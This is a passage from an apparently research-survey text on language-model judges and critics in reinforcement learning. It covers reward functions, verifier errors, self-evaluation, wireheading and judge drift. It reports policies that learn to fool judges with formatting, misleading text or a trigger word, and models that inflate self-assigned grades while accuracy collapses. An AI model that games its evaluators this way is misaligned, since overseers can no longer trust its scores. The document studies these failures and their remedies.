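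The starting values make the size of the effect hard to judge. GPT-4o writes the first reward function before any evaluator has chosen anything, so the choice of evaluator cannot explain why one tree search began at 0.001 and the other at 0.261. Baek and colleagues don't explain the gap, which could be chance because their results vary a great deal. In another experiment, three versions of graph search differed only in the kind of feedback they would receive later, and their first attempts scored 0.009, 0.301 and 0.380. If 0.261 was a lucky start, the score would probably have fallen even with a harmless evaluator. The self-evaluation figures may also be GPT-4o's own scores rather than the path-finding program's, which would be another explanation for the gap.

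If all the figures are on the same scale, the final scores are a fairer comparison than the changes. Scores guided by the oracle's measurements are higher than those guided by self-evaluation, by 0.113 under tree search and 0.073 under graph search, but the oracle-guided scores have standard deviations of about 0.2. The experiment is reasonable evidence that self-evaluation failed to improve these levels, but weak evidence for any particular amount of harm.

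Baek and colleagues also tested a simple chain, in which GPT-4o always revised its latest reward function, whatever its score. These runs added an earlier step that adjusted the scale of the rewards. The chain's average score rose from 0.162 to 0.370 by the third attempt, fell back to 0.162 by the fifth, and ended at 0.287. Tree search with the oracle started at 0.160 and ended at 0.361. The differences between search methods were not statistically significant, but the chain shows that a loop that accepts every edit can lose a better reward function it has already found.

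In one sample of its feedback, GPT-4o wrote that the levels lacked a balanced mix of bats, scorpions and spiders, and it tripled the penalty for imbalance. But none of the four stories mentions spiders. GPT-4o had replaced the requested level with a more conventional idea of a good one. The same edit added a reward for "strategic placement" and calculated it with a function that did not exist.

The oracle is also a proxy, since it doesn't check whether a level is fun. Baek and colleagues also describe its treatment of unwanted monsters inconsistently. Under their formula, a level that should contain only a bat scores 1 even if the player also meets a scorpion, but in their worked example the same level scores 0.67. An agent that filled the dungeon with every kind of monster would score very well under the formula.

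### When the policy is too weak to test a reward

Even a good measurement can rank reward functions wrongly if it is taken too early in training. A robot arm that never reaches the drawer it is supposed to open learns nothing from a reward for opening it, because that reward stays at zero. A reward for moving closer to the handle helps at once, so it looks better after a short trial. Once the arm can reach the handle, however, it may need the reward for opening the drawer, and it may learn to hover nearby if it is rewarded only for moving closer.

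*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem. It saves a checkpoint of the whole learner, including its policy, value estimator and optimiser, and trains one copy on each candidate reward for the same short period. It then scores all the copies on a common measure of task success that doesn't depend on any of the candidate rewards. Because every copy starts from the same checkpoint, no candidate benefits from starting with a better-trained policy.

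They repeat this *fork test* at several points in training and count a reward as the winner only if its lead is clear and repeated forks agree. If one reward wins throughout, they use it alone. If an early winner later loses its lead for good, they switch rewards once. If the results remain unclear, they don't switch. The extra training required is the number of checkpoints times the number of candidates times the length of each fork, so the method suits a handful of candidates.

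On FrankaCabinet, a simulated manipulation task in which success is rare, early rankings were unstable or favoured the reward that gave frequent hints. Later checkpoints produced a stable winner that was closer to the actual task. Wu and colleagues then compared several schedules, using rewards that people had structured and eight random seeds:

| Schedule | Peak success score | Final success score |
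|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the fork tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the early reward, then the task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then the task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement in the peak score but none of the improvement in the final score. The warm-up mainly helped the policy keep what it had learned. Wu and colleagues warn that peak scores varied widely between seeds.

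Programs that kept reselecting the reward during training, based on recent results, reached peaks of only 0.051 to 0.113, compared with 0.215 when the task reward was left alone. Frequent edits did harm here even though the programs chose from a small set of reasonable rewards. A critic that reacts to every dip in performance could cause the same problem, since each change of reward also makes the value estimator's predictions out of date.

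The results for rewards written by language models are less settled. The short warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one barely filtered set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a lightly curated one. When Wu and colleagues chose schedules on one group of seeds and tested them on five others, the result was 0.800 for the barely filtered set, but their tables list both 0.298 and 0.125 for the curated set. Every schedule reached the maximum score on a second task and failed on a third, so neither task showed which schedule was better.

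The fork test needs a measure of success that applies to all the candidates. Without one, a critic could still make and train the copies, but it would have to rank the results by its own judgment. A good reward can also look useless while the policy is weak, so a critic that rejects it early may never get evidence that the reward was good.

### Editing the reward or only the parameters

These systems give the language model different amounts of control over the objective:

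| System | What the model may change | What chooses between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward code | Fitness function supplied by a person |
| REvolve, Hazra and colleagues | Reward code | People's comparisons |
| CARD, Sun and colleagues | Reward code | Labelled successes and failures, then training results |
| Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues | Reward code | A model's comparisons, with a person's comments |
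| LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls | Reward code and the metrics | The model's own metrics |
| PCGRLLM, Baek and colleagues | Reward code | Path-finding program or self-evaluation |
| RHyVE, Wu and colleagues | Nothing after writing the candidates | Common measure of task success |
| AgenticControl, Narimani and Emami | The controller's gain | Fixed performance targets |

AgenticControl, the motor-tuning system described earlier, and the four-tank experiments of Shu and colleagues are among the more cautious approaches. In both, the language models adjust only the controller, so a bad suggestion gets a worse score on the same scale.

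LEARN-Opt is at the other end because language models write both the reward and the metrics used to evaluate it. OccuReward, the building controller from the first section, is in between because its language model rewrote the reward but not the comfort scores.

Feedback from a model can still improve a policy considerably. In a small grid world with a cat and some fruit, training on a model's feedback raised the cat's survival rate from 37.6 to 96.9 per cent and lowered the rate of finding fruit from 99.0 to 94.1 per cent. This is a net improvement if the cat's survival is worth more than about a twelfth as much as finding fruit. If the logs had recorded only the fruit, the training would have appeared to make the policy worse.

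## Judging improvement without a reference answer

When a language model judges whether an edit helped, its verdict is useful only if it can distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The simplest test is to keep the judge fixed and train only the policy, so that any change in scores comes from the policy's outputs. A judge is *reference-free* if it receives a question and an answer but no correct answer to compare with.

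Suppose a judge has to check the price of 17 boxes of 24 pencils at 15 cents a pencil. The answer gives 17 × 24 as 418 and the total as $62.70. The method is right, the steps are clear and the total is a sensible size, but 17 × 24 is 408, so the correct total is $61.20. A judge that redoes the multiplication will reject the answer. A judge that scores it without redoing the multiplication will tend to reward how plausible it looks. In ordinary answers, plausibility and correctness usually go together, but training a policy on the judge's scores can weaken that correlation, because a plausible wrong answer scores as high as a correct one.

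### Random errors and consistent errors

A judge makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a correct one. Let FP be the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN the share of correct answers it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, correct answers earn 1 − FN on average and wrong ones earn FP. The advantage of being correct is therefore

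J = 1 − FN − FP

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors like these. They explain that if the errors are random, training works as it would with an accurate judge, except that J scales the signal. With both error rates at 0.2, J is 0.6, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment they cite, a model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed.

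A consistent error depends on some feature of the output, which the policy can learn to produce. Suppose a policy answers 20 per cent of questions correctly, and its judge is accurate except that it accepts anything that opens with a certain phrase. If one output in a hundred has the phrase, FP is 0.01 and J is 0.99, so the judge looks excellent. But outputs with the phrase get a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2. Training therefore makes the phrase more common until nearly every output has it and J is close to zero.

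In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted random and consistent errors in an accurate checker for sums with decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did consistent false negatives, because the policy learned to avoid the format that the checker wrongly rejected. Consistent false positives did more harm. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy was 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker, 64.3 per cent when using the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, and 0.6 per cent when using "python" guaranteed one. A policy can say "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to use "python" it learned to write code that it couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number. The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

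The same thing has happened by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model whose factual answers seemed to improve under a GPT-4o judge, although only 6.7 per cent of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned a formatting style that the judge scored highly. The problem did not return after the researchers switched to a simpler judge.

### An audit that the judge never receives

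In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the gap between plausibility and correctness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with one numerical answer each. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them without a reference, and trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. For the audit, a program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the known solutions. Neither the judge nor the training process received the results.

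The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 during training, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge was already far too lenient at the start, and training made this worse.

The same model was both policy and judge, so training might have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. Zhou checked this on 128 questions by having the original model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Those it accepted after training were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. When training rewarded exact matches with the known solutions instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 0.03.

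Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although they had played no part in it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
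| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The last row shows the strictest way to combine three judges, and it still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. That was the lowest rate in three runs, which averaged 65 per cent. The panel also rejected about 36 per cent of the correct answers.

The panel fails mostly because each judge is lenient, and only partly because the judges share blind spots. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47 per cent, of the wrong answers. The overlap between their mistakes adds about 8 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about two independent votes, so larger panels may help less than their size suggests.

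Using the panel's verdict as the training reward didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share that a larger judge outside the panel accepted rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

These results come from a deliberately difficult setting, in which Zhou kept accuracy low by switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning and requiring a fixed answer format. The effect also does not always occur. When a Gemma model was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

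### Why the gap cannot exceed the error rate

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy. The judge accepts a share 1 − FN of the correct answers and a share FP of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a(1 − FN) + (1 − a)FP

Subtracting *a* gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)FP − a·FN ≤ 1 − a

The inequality holds because FP can't be more than 1 and FN can't be less than 0. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4 per cent of correct answers and 65.1 per cent of wrong ones. With accuracy at 0.209, the formula gives a pass rate of 0.716, as measured, and a gap of 0.507. The upper limit was 0.791, and training used up most of the remaining room:

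| Setting | Accuracy before training | Upper limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| GSM8K, 8B model, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Harder variant of GSM8K, 4B model with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound only restates the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 1. It becomes a prediction when we use accuracy before training to limit the gap after training, which works only if accuracy doesn't fall. In a collapse like the one caused by "python", the gap could grow well beyond the original limit.

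A small gap also doesn't prove that the judge is good. In the third row, the judge accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. A critic needs the policy's accuracy to calculate the limit, and it doesn't have that figure without an audit. The limit is also loosest on hard tasks, where most of the policy's answers are wrong.

### Committing to an answer first

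The judge in these experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked without the policy's answer. But in a test on 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when told to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own final answer before it compares anything. The judge still sees the policy's answer, but can accept it only if the two match. The false positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. About 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so the judge went from wrongly accepting roughly 65 to wrongly accepting one. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well on the full test set, with a false positive rate of about 0.01 and 97 per cent of correct answers accepted.

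The reason is easiest to see when the judge's answer is independent of the policy's. To accept a wrong answer, the judge has to arrive at the same wrong answer itself, and it can do so only on problems it gets wrong. Therefore

FP ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy)

The false positive rate of 0.719 is far above the limit of 0.07 in this case, which shows that instructing the judge to solve the problems independently was not enough to make it do so.

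The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the order of the steps, because the acceptance rule changed too. Requiring a match with a written answer leaves less room for leniency than assigning a score. Extra computation may also have helped in the Gemma experiments, where the judge that solved problems could write up to 2,048 tokens and the judge that scored answers could write only 256.

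When Zhou used the hidden-answer version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the scores from rising without real improvement, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

### Judges that cannot solve the task

If a judge solves only 20 per cent of the problems, the limit on false positives is 0.8, which offers little protection. The judge would also reject about 80 per cent of correct answers, assuming that its successes are unrelated to the policy's. If it repeated the policy's mistake on 5 per cent of wrong answers, J would be 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so learning would be slow but still in the right direction. The danger is greater when the judge and policy are copies of one model, because they are likely to share mistakes, and rewarding matching answers would then reward the most common mistake.

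Zhou found such a threshold in programming problems, using hidden tests as the audit. A program picked the candidate that the judge rated best out of 16, and the gap was the difference between the judge's pass rate for these picks and their pass rate on the hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose solutions were mostly wrong, and fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for one with 8 billion. Part of the remaining gap may come from the difficulty of deciding whether a candidate agrees with the judge's solution, since two correct programs can look quite different.

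Many goals have no single answer. A judge that wrote its own essay and accepted only essays that matched it would reward imitation. A judge that committed to a bedroom temperature of 18 degrees would reject a controller that kept the room at 17, even if the occupants preferred 17. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests instead of an answer. Settling the criteria first would stop a persuasive output from influencing them, but the judge would still have to decide whether the output met them.

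### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the small judges' scores and had the gold judge evaluate the results.

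The table gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect:

| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's scoring guides | 89.7 | Reward hacking again |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking again |
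| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In every case the small judge's own scores climbed, usually to nearly the maximum. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The gold judge wrote its scoring guides from the request alone, so the criteria were set before any answer appeared. These guides produced the highest agreement in the table but still failed in training. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor predictor of how a judge would perform as a reward.

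The scores in the last two rows make reasoning judges look more successful than they were. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring policies and found text that misled the judge about their quality instead of doing what the user asked. The gold judge still gave high scores when its instructions described this pattern. GPT-4.1, the judge on a public creative-writing benchmark, rated the same policy better than a baseline model about 90 per cent of the time. This placed the policy, which was trained from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, above several much stronger models.

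The gold judge was a proxy, as was the large reward model that stood in for people in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning judges may have done better on the gold judge's scale because training on its reasoning gave them the same weaknesses, so both overrated the same outputs. The reasoning judge trained without the gold judge's reasoning failed, which fits this explanation. If nobody had read the outputs, the experiment would have seemed to show that reasoning prevents reward hacking.

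### When raising the score beats doing the task

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider the extreme case in which a policy can set its own score. Their term for this, *wireheading*, means much the same as reward tampering. Their lemma concerns a policy that acts over many steps and receives a measured reward between 0 and 1 at each. It has three assumptions:

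1. One action, manipulation, always produces an expected measured reward of 1.
2. Actions that affect the measurement only by doing the task produce at most *r*, which is less than 1.
3. Manipulation is available in every situation.

Let γ be the discount factor. A policy that always manipulates receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. A policy that does the task once and then behaves optimally receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

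1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

This is above zero, so manipulation is always the better choice by the measured reward, however much weight the policy gives to the future.

The first assumption is very strong, because a separate judge can't always be misled. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, earns nothing if it fails, and has no effect on later steps. Manipulation then beats the best task action only if *q* is greater than the reward for that action. This makes hard tasks riskier than easy ones, which is consistent with Zhou's results. The lemma also describes the best policy under the measured reward, which training may not find.

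Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on film review classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and the grade was the reward. In a second, it still graded its answer, but the reward came from an external measure. In a third, it did no self-grading. On summaries, Llama's self-assigned reward reached about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward was external.

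On summaries, the grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it wasn't, so control over the reward explains about 0.37 of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the accuracy measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score if it uses different words. The drop in accuracy is not very surprising, because when the grade is the reward, the reward doesn't depend on the answer and the model has no reason to improve it. Mistral still kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

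### Where model judges work

Separate judges have done well in many settings. *RLSR* (2025) reports that training models on their own judgments, without reference answers, produced training dynamics comparable to those with formal verification, although smaller models needed protection against reward hacking. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model as a verifier and reported leading results in April 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks of computer tasks. Tests decide success on SWE-bench Verified, so the judge's approval alone can't produce a high score there. But the tests also have gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that, on 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks, found a solution known to be incorrect that still passed.

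Judges have an advantage when checking is easier than producing, as it was with the robot hand and the door. A judge can check a school timetable for clashes lesson by lesson without relying on plausibility or being able to build the timetable itself. This advantage can shrink as policies improve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that a reference-free verifier rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing the answers got stronger.

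Agreement with people is another argument for model judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that model judgments often align with human ones in tests of search systems, though researchers dispute whether models can replace human judges. But agreement in one field is weak evidence of agreement in another. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge with two of the paper's authors on whether software agents had broken their rules. The judge found violations in 77 per cent of 207 cases and the people in 20 per cent, and they agreed on only 40 per cent.

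Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, points out that model judges can improve search systems by human standards. For example, reordering results with a model judge raised the quality that human assessors measured. She recommends judges that are independent of the system they score, narrow questions instead of overall grades, and human-made evidence that a model couldn't guess. She also argues that a judge's past agreement with human assessors no longer validates it once developers build systems around it, because those systems' outputs differ from the ones used to test the judge. The developers then need new human judgments of the current outputs, even if the judge hasn't changed.

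## Retraining the judge alongside the policy

Collecting new human judgments every time a policy's outputs change is expensive, so some systems automatically retrain the judge on the policy's current outputs. Wang and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the evaluation aligned with a changing policy, which could exploit a judge trained only on old outputs. But the policy then determines which examples the judge learns from, and each update to the judge changes the scale on which the designers measure progress.

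### How the judge forgets what the policy no longer produces

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common and others rarer. Suppose a judge scores arithmetic answers as 2c + n, where c is 1 if the calculation is correct, n is 1 if the layout is neat, and each is otherwise 0. The policy soon learns to write neatly every time. On neat answers, the formula 2c + 5n − 4 gives the same scores, 3 for a correct calculation and 1 for a wrong one. Because the policy's current answers are all neat, retraining on them can't favour either formula, so small accidental changes could turn one into the other.

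The two formulas disagree only about messy answers. The original formula gives a correct but messy answer 2 points, which is more than it gives a wrong but neat one. The changed formula gives the correct but messy answer −2. An audit of the current answers would find nothing wrong with either formula. But if the policy tries a messy layout again, perhaps because a harder problem needs more working, the changed judge will push it back towards neat answers even when they are wrong.

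The judge can also get worse at checking the calculations if its training labels come from inside the loop, such as its own earlier verdicts or the answers the policy gives most often. These labels contain no evidence that a popular answer is wrong.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) separates a judge that changes by design from *judge collapse*, in which the judge can no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones or learns shortcuts. Scores can rise in both cases, and rescoring saved outputs with a frozen judge would not show whether the new judge was better.

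### An experiment with every possible output

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a world small enough to measure this feedback without sampling error. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality, hidden from the judge in the basic set-up. Both the policy and the judge are small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Sarr first trained the judge until its scores partly agreed with true quality. Then, in repeated rounds, the policy trained on the judge's scores while the judge retrained on the policy's outputs. Sarr ran the experiment with five random seeds.

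Because the list of outputs is complete, Sarr could calculate the policy's expected true quality, entropy, and average judge score exactly. The judge's *alignment* is the rank correlation between its scores and true quality.

In the baseline, true quality jumped in the first round and then barely moved. One seed settled at a much lower level than the others. By the third round, the policy was close to producing the same sequence every time. The judge's alignment fell, most steeply at the start, but the score it gave the policy rose throughout the run.

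Sarr then tried several remedies. The oracle condition continuously corrects the judge using true quality, so it serves as an upper bound and not a usable method. The last column, calculated from Sarr's averages, shows how much of the gap between the baseline and that bound each remedy closed.

| Condition | True quality | Alignment | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 | 0% |
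| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 | 3% |
| Several judges, averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 | 28% |
| Slower judge updates | 1.912 | 0.674 | 51% |
| Slower updates with correction | 1.977 | 0.715 | 62% |
| Oracle anchor | 2.214 | 0.993 | 100% |

Freezing the judge preserved its alignment but hardly helped the policy, probably because a frozen judge keeps its initial errors and the policy only has to find the sequences it overrates. A judge with a correlation of 0.718 across all outputs can still make large errors on the few it ranks highest, which are the ones the policy ends up producing. Three conditions in the table finished with an alignment of about 0.72, yet their true quality ranged from 1.61 to 1.98. Sarr adds that a static judge stops adapting in ways the policy may need.

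The best slower schedule updated the judge once for every ten policy updates. Sarr attributes this to the policy having more time to explore before the judge adapts to a narrow set of outputs. The correction supplied true quality for a small sample, 5 per cent in the best setting, drawn evenly from all possible outputs rather than from those the policy produces most often. An even sample includes sequences the policy no longer produces, so it can expose errors like the one about messy answers. However, the labels measure the goal, so a critic that can't measure the goal would have to get them from someone else.

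The gains are probably smaller than they look. Sarr reported the best of three slower schedules and, for the correction, the best of up to six combinations of schedule and sample size, so luck inflates the reported figures. Some of the improvement also comes from avoiding bad runs. Averaging several judges' scores removed the one poor seed without raising the level the other seeds reached. If 1.747 is roughly that level, about half of the slower schedule's advantage over the baseline also comes from avoiding bad runs.

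This is one author's toy study, published as a blog post, with an artificial quality function, one type of network and no language. Sarr makes no claim about how the remedies would perform in larger models.

### A language model that learned from its own verdicts

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a comparable loop with a real language model, in some cases for a simulated year. The model, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, attempted 30 shopping requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A judge chose which attempts were worth learning from, and the model trained on them overnight. Each morning, the model was scored from 0 to 100 on 50 other tasks. When the model judged its own attempts, the nightly training changed both the policy and the judge.

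| Judge | Runs | Day 7 | Day 14, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome (oracle) | 5 | 62 | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | 5 | – | 41.6 ± 23.1 |
| The model itself | 4 | 55 | 27.0 ± 11.9 |
| The model itself, given the user's reaction | 5 | 45 | 23.1 ± 17.0 |
| No learning | 5 | – | 14.2 ± 2.2 |

A fifth run with the model as its own judge crashed early. All nine completed self-judging runs ended below their day-7 scores, and by day 14 they no longer reliably scored higher than runs without learning. In a separate set of five runs, in which the model judged itself with the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and had fallen to 5 after a year. Nightly training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but scores fell with all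 of them.

The model learned a narrow skill, which was to buy something at all. Before training, it made a purchase in only 19 per cent of test tasks. After two weeks of training with the oracle, it did so in 99 per cent, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying.

The results don't isolate evaluator drift, because Kongsilp never used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Between 17 and 47 per cent of the attempts that self-judging models accepted were failures, but the judge may have become more lenient, or its original errors may have accumulated in the policy. The comparison with the oracle is also confounded, because models trained with the other judges also got a second try at failed tasks and extra training on pairs of better and worse attempts.

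Later experiments used a separate, frozen judge that read only the user's reaction. With users who responded plainly, the first version averaged 39.7 ± 21.3 on day 14, against 16.1 ± 11.1 for self-judging. With more realistic users, three of the second version's five runs collapsed on the first day. The judge had counted polite thanks from departing customers as success, so the model learned from attempts in which it had bought nothing. These runs collapsed faster than the self-judging ones, even though their judge couldn't drift.

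A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of the attempts they learned from were failures, but they learned from only about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the oracle. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

The same judge failed on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which customers can't see whether the agent has changed their booking correctly. It correctly recognised when customers were thanking the agent, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training with this judge cut the share of tasks that a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed from 23 to 4 per cent. Training on the true outcome also lowered the score, to 13 per cent, perhaps because most of the successful examples came from airline tasks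 and the model got worse at other tasks.

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is a better test because all the models start at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reaction-reading judge learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

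Sharing weights between judge and policy may cause trouble even when the judge has no control over the reward. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained one adapter both to write programs and to compare and repair them, while unit tests supplied the reward. The pass rate on training problems rose from 59 to 70 per cent between the first and sixth rounds. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, the pass rate fell from 79.6 per cent before training to 77.4 per cent after it, a loss of fewer than four problems in a single-seed run. The KL divergence from the original model is a clearer sign of drift. After five rounds, it was 34 times as large as for a model trained only to write programs. Repair examples had 20 times the weight of comparisons, so learning to judge may not have been the main cause.

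### A judge that changes only at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) puts much stricter limits on how a judge can change. The system keeps an archive of programs, each containing agents that perform tasks and agents that judge them. A language model edits the programs to create new ones. During each period, called an *epoch*, one frozen judge scores every task agent. At the next checkpoint, rival judges from the archive compete with it on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with human or objective verdicts. For paper reviewing, the anchor is 100 research papers with known accept or reject decisions.

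The comparison penalises small samples. A judge's score is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for its accuracy, based on its right and wrong verdicts. A challenger with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 scores 0.53, while an incumbent with 70 out of 100 scores 0.62 and keeps its place. If a challenger wins, the program deletes every result that depended on the old judge, so that it doesn't rank agents on two scales. Because the intervals between checkpoints double, the total rescoring work is at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

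Let Q(e) be the true score of judge e on the anchor, b(e) its estimated score and η the largest error in any estimate. The winner has the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Replacing the judge can therefore lower the anchor score by at most 2η. In some experiments, the criterion itself also changes at a checkpoint, because the system collects papers or code that the old judge accepted and rewards the next judge for rejecting them. If this shifts any judge's score by at most δ, the bound becomes

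Q_next(new) ≥ Q_current(old) − 2η − δ

With η at 0.03 and δ at 0.05, one replacement could lower the score by up to 0.11, and five could lower it by up to 0.55, so the bound alone doesn't rule out a gradual decline. If the program scores every judge on the whole anchor and never changes the criterion, η and δ are zero and the score can't fall. The inequality doesn't limit the gap between the anchor and the goal. Even if the human decisions are right, a judge's accuracy on similar papers, estimated from 80 correct verdicts on 100 papers, has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

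Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a search that used fixed evaluation:

| Task | Fixed evaluation | Changing judge | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests on 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, programming | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests on 166 tasks |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% | 40.5% | Acceptance by four model reviewers |
| Writing mathematical proofs | 3.73 of 7 | 4.33 of 7 | Three model graders |

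The programming gains are two tasks out of 28 and three out of 166. The gain in paper writing is much larger, and most of it remains when the two searches use about the same number of tokens. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the acceptance rates without that reviewer are still 25.7 and 43.7 per cent. No human experts assessed the papers. For proofs, the scores without the system's own grader are 3.60 and 4.03, while an existing hand-built system scores 4.08.

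Replacing a fixed reviewer can help. In one test, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer identify the better ones. Fixed reviewers also accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Training a new reviewer to reject machine-written papers that its predecessor had accepted brought the two acceptance rates close together. However, the new reviewer was 80 per cent accurate on papers with known decisions, compared with 88 per cent for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search.

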